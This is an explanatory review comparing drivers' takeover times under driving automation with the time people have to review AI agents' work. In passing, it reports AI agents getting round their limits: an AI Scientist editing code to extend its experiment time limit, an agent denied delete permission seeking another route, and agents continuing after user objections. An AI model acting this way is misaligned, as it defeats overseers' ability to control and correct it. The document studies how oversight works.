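# How much time human overseers have: taking over from driving automation and reviewing AI output

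## Time available and time needed

Human oversight of an automated system means a person watches what the system does and can correct or stop it. Drivers do this when they supervise a car that steers and brakes by itself. Programmers, office workers and scientists do it when they check what an artificial intelligence (AI) system has written, or approve what it is about to do. In both settings, the person has to catch an error early enough to prevent or reverse the harm, so how useful the oversight is depends partly on how much time the person has.

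A driver may have seconds to take over from driving automation, while someone reviewing a report drafted by AI may have days. But AI systems also send emails, delete files and start other programs without pausing, and they can produce more work than anyone reads. Comparing the two jobs requires a common way of measuring time. Driving is the natural place to start because researchers have so often measured how long people take to resume control of a car. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 such studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*.

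### Who watches the road

The usual terms for driving automation come from SAE International, an association of engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself wherever a typical driver could). Levels 2 and 3 matter most for takeovers.

At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver does everything else. The automation recognises only some of what happens on the road, so the driver must watch throughout and intervene at once when something goes wrong. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page summary from the US road safety agency, describes the driver's role as "You drive, you monitor."

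At Level 3, conditional automation, the system also monitors the road. It works only in the conditions its manufacturer designed it for, such as slow motorway traffic, and in those conditions the person in the driver's seat may look away. That person must still respond to a takeover request, an alert to resume control. The car issues the request when it is about to leave those conditions or when the automation has failed, and SAE International's definition requires the request to come early enough for a proper response. At Level 4 nobody needs to respond, because the car can bring itself to a safe stop.

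These levels define a person's role, not how well they perform it, so a car can have an assigned supervisor without anyone watching the road. In SAE International's example, a driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the driver's role. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep still counts as the person who must take over.

The level of automation also affects when measurement starts. Zhang and colleagues define takeover time as the time from a takeover request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. The time budget runs from the same moment until a collision or another limit of the automation, such as the end of the lane markings. At Level 3, both normally start with the alert. At Level 2 there may be no alert, in which case both start when the hazard comes into view, whether or not the driver is looking.

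### Where people review an agent's work

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a command line, email or a browser. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains in *Trustworthy agents in practice* that an agent works in a loop, whereas a chatbot answers and stops. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. In Anthropic's example, an agent processes photographed receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each one, identifies the vendor and the amount, chooses a category and files the claim through the employer's expense system. If that system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether to look up the company's policy.

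A person can review an AI system's work before it starts, while it runs or after it ends. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, calls these practices steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing.

**Before the work**, the user can read a plan. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode in which it lays out everything it intends to do and waits for the user to edit or approve it. This kind of review has the least time pressure, since the work hasn't started. But agents revise their plans when they run into errors or gaps, so the work may differ from the plan the user approved.

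**During the work**, review takes two forms, which leave the user very different amounts of time. With a permission prompt, the agent requests approval for one action and waits for the user's answer before running it. Alternatively, the user can let the agent run, watch it, and interrupt when something looks wrong. The agent does not wait in this case, so the user is in much the same position as a Level 2 driver.

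Users appear to move from approving individual actions towards monitoring the agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the figure was above 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the longest 0.1% lasted more than 40 minutes. Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which may be right. But people also interrupted because the agent was slow or because they wanted to do the next step themselves, so the rate is a loose measure of how closely they were watching.

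**After the work**, the user inspects a finished document, a code change or a log. This inspection can fail even with unlimited time. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, averaging over each fly and then over the group. It used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted error, and someone checking only the answer would have accepted it.

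*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that AI agents make errors that output review misses, and concludes that people must supervise agents while they run. The fruit fly case supports the first claim but not the second. The researchers found the shortcut afterwards, once they looked at how the agent had reached its number. They would have missed it if they had read only the result, but finding an error late does little harm when nobody has used the analysis yet.

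*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for confirmation before high-impact actions, and for an undo function where one is technically possible. Confirmation must come before an irreversible action. If an agent acts first and asks afterwards, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the exchange as "notification rather than control".

### The steps of supervision

Whatever the setting, a supervisor has to get through the same steps.

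| Step | Driver supervising partial automation | Person supervising an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees a stopped truck ahead | Sees an odd total on an invoice |
| Understand | Realises that the car is not slowing down | Traces the total to a misread receipt |
| Decide | Chooses between braking and steering | Chooses between fixing the invoice and stopping the agent |
| Act | Moves a foot to the pedal and presses it | Edits the draft or presses "stop" |
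| Wait for the effect | The car loses speed | The agent halts |

The first four rows follow the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*, a 2021 manual for estimating how often people will fail at important tasks, such as those a reactor crew performs in an emergency. The manual also includes coordination between teams. Zhang and colleagues divide a driver's takeover into nearly the same stages, plus one for getting hands and feet back to the controls.

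The wait for an intervention to take effect has its own row because it is easy to forget. A car at 100 km/h, braking hard at 7 metres per second squared, needs about four seconds and 55 metres to stop. Takeover time excludes this wait because it ends at the driver's first input. With AI agents the wait is usually shorter, but the intervention may have no effect. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of incidents, includes cases in which the agent received the user's objection and carried on.

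Supervision can succeed only if the steps, added together, take less time than there is:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time to take effect < time available

The time available runs from the first sign of trouble that a person could see until the harm can no longer be prevented or reversed. For a driver, this is the time budget. For someone overseeing AI, it is the review window, the time in which a person can examine an output or action and still prevent or reverse its effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses essentially this condition to judge whether an operator's action is feasible. Its window closes when the action would no longer help, typically because the damage is irreversible, and any delay before the warning sign appears reduces the time available. If an agent's mistake takes ten minutes to appear on a screen, the supervisor has ten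 fewer minutes to respond.

People respond at different speeds, and some situations are more urgent than others, so the commission treats the time required and the time available as probability distributions and calculates the chance that the time required is longer. That chance can be appreciable even when the average time available is well above the average time required, because a slow response sometimes occurs when little time is available.

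Meeting the condition does not guarantee success either. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what else an overseer needs: authority to intervene, the relevant skill, willingness, and situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Some of these requirements add to the time needed. A supervisor who has lost track of the agent has to catch up before deciding anything, and catching up can be slow. Passi and Singh describe a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. At an ordinary 240 words a minute, the messages would take half an hour to read, compared with a few seconds for the answer.

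### Time per decision

The review window belongs to a single item, but reviewers rarely have a single item. Time per decision is a reviewer's available time divided by the number of items to judge in it:

time per decision = reviewer's available time ÷ number of items

Suppose an agent drafts 30 letters, none of which goes out before Friday, and the person responsible has two hours to review them. Each letter has a review window of several days, but the reviewer has an average of only four minutes for it. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the reviewer will skip some letters or skim them all, and the long window won't help unless someone finds more hours for review within it. The time available to review an item is the shorter of its review window and the working time the reviewer can give it, and it can become very short when many agents are at work.

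### Two ways to miss the window

Suppose a car under partial automation is travelling at 100 km/h behind a vehicle that hides a stationary truck in their lane. The vehicle swerves away when the truck is 50 metres from the car, and the automation fails to detect the truck. The driver has 1.8 seconds before hitting it. Braking alone takes 55 metres, so even a driver who reacted instantly could not stop in time, though swerving might work.

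Suppose instead that the road is clear and the truck is visible from 300 metres, almost 11 seconds away. A driver who needs three seconds to start braking, about the average in an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, would stop with some 160 metres to spare. But this driver is reading a phone and looks up with two seconds left. The crash may look much the same from outside, even though the driver had plenty of time to stop.

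Both cases also occur in office work. Suppose an AI agent billing a client for travel costs misreads a $140 hotel receipt as $1,400. If it emails the invoice immediately, a user watching the screen sees the wrong total at about the same time as the client. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. If the invoice instead sits in a drafts folder for three days before it is sent, the user has plenty of time for a one-minute check, but the wrong total still reaches the client if the user never opens the draft.

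*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* divides real incidents the same way. In some, nobody noticed the failure before it affected later actions or other people. In others, the failure was visible but people had no real chance to stop it, because the agent either finished faster than anyone could react or never paused for approval.

The nuclear manual puts the distinction into a formula. It splits the probability of failure, P, into Pt, the probability that the time is too short for people working at a normal pace, and Pc, the probability that they fail although the time is sufficient, for instance by not detecting the problem:

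P = 1 − (1 − Pt)(1 − Pc)

With invented values of 2% for Pt and 10% for Pc, the total is 11.8%. Eliminating the time shortage would lower it only to 10%, while halving the other kind of failure would lower it to 6.9%. If the two values were swapped, eliminating the time shortage would help more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also cites experiments in which having far more time than a task required did not lower the error rate, although extra time can let people notice and correct a mistake.

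The formula suggests testing any particular failure by asking whether a competent person, already looking and working at a normal pace, would have managed the task. If not, the window was too short; otherwise, the problem was attention, skill or judgement. The test is harder to apply to cases like the reviewer with 30 letters and two hours. Someone who examines only one letter sees days of unused time and blames carelessness, but the reviewer had an average of four minutes per letter.

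The main danger when people oversee AI could be that they have too little time to step in, or that they have enough time but aren't looking. Which it is matters because the two problems need different remedies. Holding every invoice for an hour would help the user who was watching the screen, but not the one who left a draft unopened for three days.

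## Four views on whether AI overseers have more time

People who build, sell and study AI agents disagree about whether users have more time to step in than drivers do. Some treat reviewing AI output as unhurried. Others think agents work so fast and produce so much that reviewers have little time too. A third view is that whoever builds the system determines how much time reviewers have. A fourth is that software should do the fast checks and people should make the slower judgements. These views overlap, and some people hold two of them.

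### Review of AI output is unhurried

A person reviewing AI output can usually take more time if they need it, because a draft has no effect until somebody relies on it, and the reviewer often decides when that happens. Before sending a memo drafted by AI, a reader can stop halfway, go back to the first page, look up a citation or ask a colleague. A programmer can run code before anyone depends on it. A driver can't pause to check in these ways because the car keeps moving.

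Few people seem to defend this position outright. Parts of it appear mostly as assumptions in what companies tell their customers. For example, AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, by three security specialists at Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes generative AI as producing "output that humans review and use at their discretion". It contrasts this with agents, which act at machine speed and with real consequences, so the assumption of ample time applies only to people reviewing text.

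OpenAI extended the promise to agents. Passi and Singh recount that when it announced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users "you're always in control". The agent would ask permission before any consequential action, and the user could interrupt it or take over the browser at any point. On this account, a permission prompt puts the user back in the position of the memo's reader, because the agent has stopped and leaving the prompt unanswered only causes delay.

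The biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed shows what reviewers can do when they have time. The team runs its agents on test tasks and goes through the outputs and logs afterward, rather than watching the agents work. In one task, an agent had to label whether a fruit fly's leg was planted or swinging at each moment. The lead researcher began with a simple plot of the left and right legs. They should alternate when a fly walks, so a plot where they don't means the analysis has already gone wrong.

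A subtler error would not show up in that plot. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs without an error message and the graph still looks plausible. Someone watching the agent live would have little chance of spotting the shift. With a free afternoon, they could find it by going back to the data, but only if they already knew that such errors happen.

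So the view is strongest when output stays unused until a competent person reviews it. It applies much less to output that another program uses immediately. The control that OpenAI promises also depends on the user knowing when to exercise it. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done.

### Speed and volume bring the short window back

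The fullest case that people cannot keep up is *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Samir Passi of the research institute Data & Society. They argue that agents generate intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. They add that the record of those steps is scattered across reasoning, tool calls, plans and messages between components, some of which change or disappear during the run. The user is also expected to judge whether each step is accurate and safe, and what it might cause later, while trying to finish a job.

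That argument is about the time available. Their more distinctive argument is about the time needed, and they sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". It goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that the more an automatic system does, the less practice and awareness its operator has when it fails. She called this an "irony of automation". A programmer who spends the day approving an agent's code writes less code and knows the program less well, and then struggles to find even a simple fault. The time needed for review could therefore outgrow the time available, even if the time available stays the same.

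Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe a potential feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's approval, but a tired reviewer approves whatever reads fluently. If the developer counts those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Reviewers will then check the summaries even less carefully, making the next round of approvals less reliable still.

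Their evidence for the loss of skill is uneven. It includes programmers' own accounts of losing concentration, research on over-reliance on chatbots, and an initial finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay this way is quite different from supervising an agent.

They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent's user has to authorise actions within a plan that is already under way. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but say that explanations can be wrong and that noticing the errors takes the same judgement that heavy use weakens. The third is that well-aligned AI will need no overseer. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this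 and that careless approvals could spoil the AI's training.

The reply about search engines is convincing about how hard the task is, but less so about time. Reconstructing an agent's plan is laborious, yet the user can spend an hour on it if the agent really does wait at the prompt. The user's problem in that situation is the dozens of prompts that follow.

Passi and Singh add that an agent can go wrong when it turns a goal into a plan or when it turns the plan into actions. A mistaken assumption near the start carries into everything that follows. They think watching an agent live is harder than auditing it later, because the watcher faces the same excess of information and also has to keep pace with the agent. More reliable agents may make this worse, since users who rarely see a failure become complacent.

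The difficulty grows when there are several agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this **oversight saturation** in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. Agents act faster and on a larger scale than their overseers can keep up with, and the activity compounds as an organisation adds agents. Reviewers start to over-trust what they see and, after repeated requests, approve by reflex. Some disengage, and over the years reviewers may lose the skill to review.

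Saturation can also go unnoticed, because approvals keep arriving on schedule and oversight may seem to work for a long time before a serious error gets through. A manager who monitors only the length of the queue would see an improvement, because reviewers who have stopped reading clear it quickly.

One of the framework's examples shows how an error spreads between agents. In mid-2025, in AI Village, a public experiment where agents from several companies share a workspace, OpenAI's model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for it. This is a poor example of overseers having little time, because people noticed the mistake and had days to correct it. They repeatedly told the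 agents that there was no list, but this had no effect.

Stopping a chain of agents can also fail. A lead agent may start other agents to do parts of a job, and if someone shuts down only the lead agent, the others may keep running unseen. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown signal down the chain and setting a time limit on each agent in case the signal doesn't arrive.

In Oreskovic's *How to run a company when the AI agents vastly outnumber the humans* (2026), Zach Maybury, chief technology officer of the betting company DraftKings, says, "We will never have enough humans to insert in all those loops." Jason Bloomberg, who runs the advisory firm Intellyx, applies the argument to whole organisations in SiliconANGLE's *Why 'human in the loop' falls short* (2026). He uses the term "governance lag" for the gap between agents, which act in seconds, and meetings, audits and legal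 reviews, which take hours to months. Even with an alert supervisor and a working stop button, a firm could act too late if it had to hold a meeting before deciding whether to stop an agent.

### The window is a design choice

A driver's time budget depends on speed and distance, which nobody can suspend while the driver thinks, but a reviewer's depends largely on software. A builder can make an agent hold an email in an outbox for an hour, edit a copy of a database rather than the original, or prepare a payment without releasing it. On this view, someone chooses how fast the machine acts, and anyone who complains that people can't keep up should ask who made that choice.

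Passi and Singh hold both this view and the previous one. They think people struggle to oversee today's agents because companies have designed the agents to be seamless, and they want builders to add "deliberate points of friction" where a user can inspect, redirect or halt the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi list more options, some of which create time for review. With action gating, the agent can't take a consequential step until someone explicitly verifies it, and with batch review it finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together. Other options are meant to make people use the time they have. A reviewer might have to record a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind.

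The term "friction" covers both delays, which give the reviewer more time, and required questions, which take time to answer. If a builder adds questions without adding delay, a reviewer who is already short of time could have even less.

Reid and colleagues would make the system's pace depend on its reviewers. An organisation sets the largest workload a reviewer can sustain at each level of risk. If the load exceeds that limit, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. This turns the formula for time per decision around. The reviewer in the earlier example had two hours for 30 letters, each needing a ten-minute check:

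largest number of letters = 120 minutes ÷ 10 minutes = 12

The other 18 letters would wait, or someone would find three more hours of reviewer time. Reid and colleagues suggest checking whether the limit is right by measuring how long requests wait and how long reviewers spend on each, and by planting known errors to count how many reviewers catch. They also want reviewers to have the authority to stop agents and roll back staged actions.

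ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, describes a stricter, emerging model in which an agent must stop before any high-risk operation, such as a financial transfer, and get a person's cryptographic signature. The signature makes the approval easy to audit, but it can't show whether the person read the request before signing.

Delays of this sort work only if the agent can't change them, so the builder has to put them out of the agent's reach. Passi and Singh describe a test that the company Sakana AI ran on its AI Scientist, an agent for automating research. Users could limit how long an experiment ran. When experiments went over the limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit rather than make the experiments faster.

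The commercial objection is harder to answer. Bloomberg lists mandatory delays, rate limits and multi-person approvals among the common remedies, and agrees that any successful project will need many such techniques. But companies buy agents to go faster and employ fewer people, and he expects that pressure to override the safeguards. He proposes instead that agents assist and never make decisions that directly affect the business, but this would seem to face the same pressure. Passi and Singh concede that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action. Other industries accept deliberate delays, as banks do when they hold a suspicious payment, so the commercial objection can't be decisive everywhere, though it may well be for routine work where mistakes do little harm.

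### Automated reviewers should take the fast checks

The last view is that people are too slow for some checks, which should be automated instead. A second model or a fixed set of rules decides in a fraction of a second whether an action may run. People write the rules, approve plans, examine results and decide the few cases in which a mistake would be very serious.

Amazon is the most vocal advocate of this view. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* summarises an interview with Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, who compares the person approving an agent's actions to an emergency room nurse. On the first day the nurse responds to every alarm. After weeks of false alarms the nurse becomes less disciplined, and eventually someone misses a real emergency. Brandwine expects approvers to do a good job at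 first, then an okay one, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Giving approvers more time for each request wouldn't address the loss of attention he describes.

Matt Garman, who heads AWS, argues from arithmetic. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*, reports his example of an agent that errs on 0.1% of its steps and takes 1,000 steps. Garman put its chance of success at about 35%. The exact figure is slightly higher:

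0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that a single one ruins the task and that nobody catches any. A reviewer is supposed to change the last assumption. If a check caught 99% of the errors, one step in 100,000 would still go wrong undetected, and the chance of a clean run would rise to 99%. If it caught half, the chance would be 61%. A person spending one minute on each step would need almost 17 hours per task. That is a fair argument for automating the check, provided the automated version catches enough errors.

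AWS's security specialists want fixed controls outside the agent, which they call a security box, to govern which tools it can use and what data it can reach. They argue that a language model can't be relied on to enforce its own limits, because a malicious instruction hidden in a document can override its developer's instructions. At first, a person would also make the final decision on high-consequence operations, such as financial transactions or changes to valuable data. They warn that people who had to approve everything would start doing so by reflex, and the company would be blaming "humans who have been placed in a position to fail".

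They also propose a way to reduce human oversight gradually. The organisation records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what then happened. If the record for one type of operation stays good, people move from approving it beforehand to reviewing it afterwards, and the agent may eventually do it alone. If the record worsens, people go back to approving it beforehand. The weak point is the record of what people decided, because a reviewer who approves by reflex will agree with the agent almost every time. Unless somebody checks the outcomes carefully, that agreement will look like evidence that the agent needs less oversight.

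Amazon sells much of this technology. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes AWS Greenlight, which became available in preview on 1 December 2026. Customers write rules for their agents in plain language, and the service turns them into strict limits and enforces them. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) explains that the service also searches the rules for gaps and conflicts, including combinations of access that would let an agent do something nobody intended. Greenlight relies on automated reasoning, a branch of computer science that uses mathematical logic to prove statements, so customers don't have to test every situation separately. Another Amazon product, GuardDuty, looks for security threats, and AWS argues that threats moving at machine speed require an automated response.

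Anthropic has a similar product, an "auto mode" in Claude Code, which it presents as a safer way to skip permissions. A model makes most of the decisions that users would otherwise be prompted to make. Unlike the fixed rules in Amazon's approach, which are predictable but cover only what their writers anticipated, a model can evaluate unfamiliar actions, though it may get them wrong.

Amazon sells a replacement for human approval, so it has an interest in telling customers that such approval fails, though that doesn't make the criticism wrong. Passi and Singh, who work for a nonprofit institute, make much the same complaint about leaving users to take the blame for failures that others helped cause. Some support also comes from buyers. Anthony Moisant, the information and security chief of the job site Indeed, told the conference that Oreskovic covered that companies should constantly test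 the results of AI processes against the outcomes they want.

A proof that an agent will obey a rule is only as useful as the rule. If the billing agent from the earlier example has to stop at any hotel charge above $500, it will stop when it misreads the $140 receipt as $1,400, but not when it misreads it as $410. Diya Jolly of the accounting software firm Xero made a similar distinction at the same conference. She said an agent can do a lot alone where the right outcome is definite and testable, but it is much harder to remove people where the decision requires judgement.

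Agents may also find ways around a rule. Brandwine describes an agent that was supposed to upgrade a database and fixated on deleting and recreating it. When it lacked permission to delete it, the agent looked for another way to get the same result. Explaining why the action was forbidden worked much better, he said. Amazon therefore layers its controls. It bans destructive actions outright, caps each agent's privileges and sets narrower permissions for each task.

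The work that this view leaves to people is also difficult. Passi and Singh's laboratory argued about how much method to write into an agent's instructions. If scientists write too little, the agent fills the gaps with its own assumptions, but if they write too much, they have done most of the thinking that the agent was supposed to save. Plans can also mislead. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Results are hard to judge because an acceptable answer can hide a flawed method, as it did in the fruit fly analysis that used one fly to stand for the whole group. These are problems of knowledge and attention, and more time for review does not solve them.

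### Where the views agree and where they part

The four views are compatible in many ways. While the billing agent's invoices sit in a drafts folder, the user can review them at leisure. If the agent starts producing 2,000 a day, the user no longer can, however long each draft sits there. The company could then hold every invoice for a day, use a rule to approve the ordinary ones and ask a person to review the unusual ones. Each of the four views would be right about some part of that arrangement. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi themselves recommend automated checks for properties that require no judgement, and AWS would start with people making the high-consequence decisions.

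What they disagree about is which part is typical, and how much a remedy for one shortage does for the other. Several factual questions bear on that:

1. How long do drivers need to resume control? If even a practised action like braking takes several seconds after a spell of inattention, an overseer who first has to work out what an agent is doing will probably need more.
2. Did drivers in real crashes run out of time, or were they not looking? If most had time and missed the hazard anyway, the unhurried view offers less reassurance than it seems to.
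3. Does a longer review catch more errors? Both the unhurried view and the case for delay need the answer to be yes, at least for reviewers who are trying.
4. How soon can an agent's action no longer be undone? The case for a short window is strong if the harm is typically complete within seconds, and much weaker if most actions stay reversible for days.
5. What does volume do to the time per decision, and to the care people take as the permission prompts accumulate? This decides whether a long window for each item means anything in practice.
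6. Can builders make systems wait for people, and will companies keep the delay once it starts to cost them money?
7. Can automated reviewers cover the windows that are too short for people? That depends on which errors they miss, and on whether a person would have caught those.

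## How long drivers take to resume control

When a car asks its driver to take over, the driver usually starts to brake or steer within about three seconds. Drivers need longer to steer steadily and to work out what the surrounding traffic is doing. A few respond far later than average. Published takeover times normally cover only the time until the driver first brakes or steers.

### What a takeover experiment times

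In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment whose method later researchers often borrowed. They put 32 BMW employees in a simulator, where the car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at up to 120 km/h. The participants did a visual search task, half on a handheld tablet and half on a screen in the centre console. The researchers had told them that the automation was flawless and that they didn't need to watch it unless it signalled them to take over.

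After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved into the next lane and revealed an accident. At the same moment, a tone sounded and an icon appeared on the instrument panel. Half the drivers were five seconds from the crashed cars, and the other half were seven seconds away. They could stop in their own lane or move into the free middle lane.

Cameras, an eye tracker and sensors in the car recorded when each driver:

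- looked away from the task
- looked at the road
- touched the steering wheel
- first braked or steered on purpose

The takeover time ends when the driver begins to brake or steer. The researchers ignored turns of the wheel below 2 degrees, which may only keep the car in its lane, and presses of the brake pedal below 10% of its range. On average, drivers given five seconds to take over began braking after 2.06 seconds and steering after 2.27 seconds. Drivers given seven seconds began later, braking after 3.10 seconds and steering after 3.65 seconds.

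Some other researchers stop timing at any driver input, and others stop when the hands return to the wheel, which happens earlier. Differences of a few tenths of a second between experiments may therefore mean very little.

### The average takeover takes 2.72 seconds

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 mean takeover times from 129 experimental studies published between 2000 and 2018, with 4,556 participants in total. These means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

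Each of the 520 figures is an average for a group of people in one experimental condition, so individual drivers varied more than that range suggests. Much of the variation comes from what the experimenters asked people to do. Zhang and colleagues cite one experiment, by De Winter and others, in which participants had to brake when they saw a conspicuous red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, by Politis and others, drivers received a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds.

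Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiment to find out what makes drivers faster or slower. If the only change in an experiment is whether drivers are holding a phone, the phone probably caused any difference in their times. The researchers averaged these differences wherever at least four studies had made the same comparison.

| Change in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
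|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s* |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s* |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s* |
| Takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual one | −1.41 s* |

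\* From five or fewer studies.

A handheld device slows drivers down so much partly because they have to put it down and move their arms. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which this movement took longer than noticing and processing the alert. Someone overseeing an AI agent from a keyboard avoids most of that delay, so the driving figures may overstate how long it takes to press "stop".

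The sizes of these effects are less certain than their directions. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages to estimate the effect of each condition while holding the others constant. For an urgent takeover with an audible alert, a visual task and no device in the hands, the model predicts a takeover time of 2.15 seconds. Adding a handheld device raises the prediction to 2.71 seconds. This increase of 0.56 seconds is less than half the effect in the table.

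Average takeover time was 2.14 seconds under partial automation (Level 2) and 2.80 seconds at Level 3 and above. Level 2 drivers would be expected to respond sooner because they have to watch the road, but the experiments at higher levels also tended to allow more time and to give participants something else to do. A model that holds urgency, alerts and tasks constant still predicts a gap of about half a second (1.62 seconds at Level 2 and 2.15 at Level 3 and above).

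### What the averages leave out

The Level 2 figure is weak evidence of how long drivers take to resume control without a warning, because only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without a takeover request.

In comparisons within the same experiment, drivers resumed control 0.58 seconds sooner when they received a request. The 34 averages without a request still had a lower mean than those with one, at 2.40 seconds compared with 2.75. Experiments without requests mostly involved Level 2, where participants had to watch the road, so the difference between the two means does not measure the effect of a request.

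Nearly all of the 129 experiments took place in simulators, and only five used a real car. Zhang and colleagues point out that people who know they can't get hurt may feel less need to hurry. Some takeover times reported from real cars are indeed shorter. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) calculate an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The manufacturers' own averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The drivers and situations may also have differed, so this comparison doesn't show how much a simulator slows people down.

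The averages are also biased in the other direction, because experimenters can't record a takeover time for a driver who never responds, so they leave that driver out of the calculation. If nine drivers take three seconds each and the tenth does nothing, the average is three seconds. Some of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled included drivers who never responded, so the averages are too low as a description of everyone who faced the hazard.

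Practice shortens takeover times further. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and they were about a second faster the second time. Many participants therefore expected to have to take over, unlike a driver whose automation fails after months of uneventful commuting.

### Drivers use the time they are given

In the table of effects, a longer time budget slowed drivers down as much as a handheld device did, which suggests that takeover time doesn't simply measure how fast people can respond. An earlier review of 25 studies by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, also found that takeover times rose with the time budget. Mean takeover times were 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for budgets of three, four, six and seven seconds respectively.

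Zhang and colleagues explain why drivers with more time take longer to resume control by using a distinction that the psychologist Heikki Summala drew for ordinary driving, between being able to respond quickly and having a reason to. A driver with two seconds to spare brakes at once, while one with ten can check the mirrors, shift into a comfortable position and then take the wheel. The second driver takes longer, but the takeover may well be safer.

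The lack of a consistent age effect fits this explanation. Older people have slower simple reactions, yet Zhang and colleagues found no clear difference in takeover time between age groups within the same experiment, even when one group averaged about 20 years old and the other about 70. Older drivers may compensate by taking over promptly even when they don't have to, or by becoming less absorbed in other tasks.

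Six of the experiments that Liang and colleagues list tested more than one time budget and reported a mean takeover time for each budget. The first row is the BMW experiment. Subtracting the takeover time from the budget gives the time left for the manoeuvre.

| Time budgets tested (s) | Mean takeover time (s) | Time left (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 7 | 2.10, 2.89 | 2.90, 4.11 |
| 4.5, 7.5 | 2.07, 1.91 | 2.43, 5.59 |
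| 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 | 1.72, 5.20 |
| 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 | 2.25, 5.21 |
| 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 | 2.95, 5.55, 7.40 |
| 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 | 0.93, 4.02, 7.53, 11.92 |

Drivers don't always take longer to respond when they have more time. In Clark and Feng's experiment, they responded slightly sooner with a budget of 7.5 seconds than with one of 4.5 seconds. In the experiment in the last row, takeover time stopped rising once the budget reached 11 seconds. In every experiment, drivers still had most of the extra time left when they first acted. The BMW drivers who had two more seconds used about 0.8 seconds of that before their first input, which left them about 1.2 more seconds to avoid the crash.

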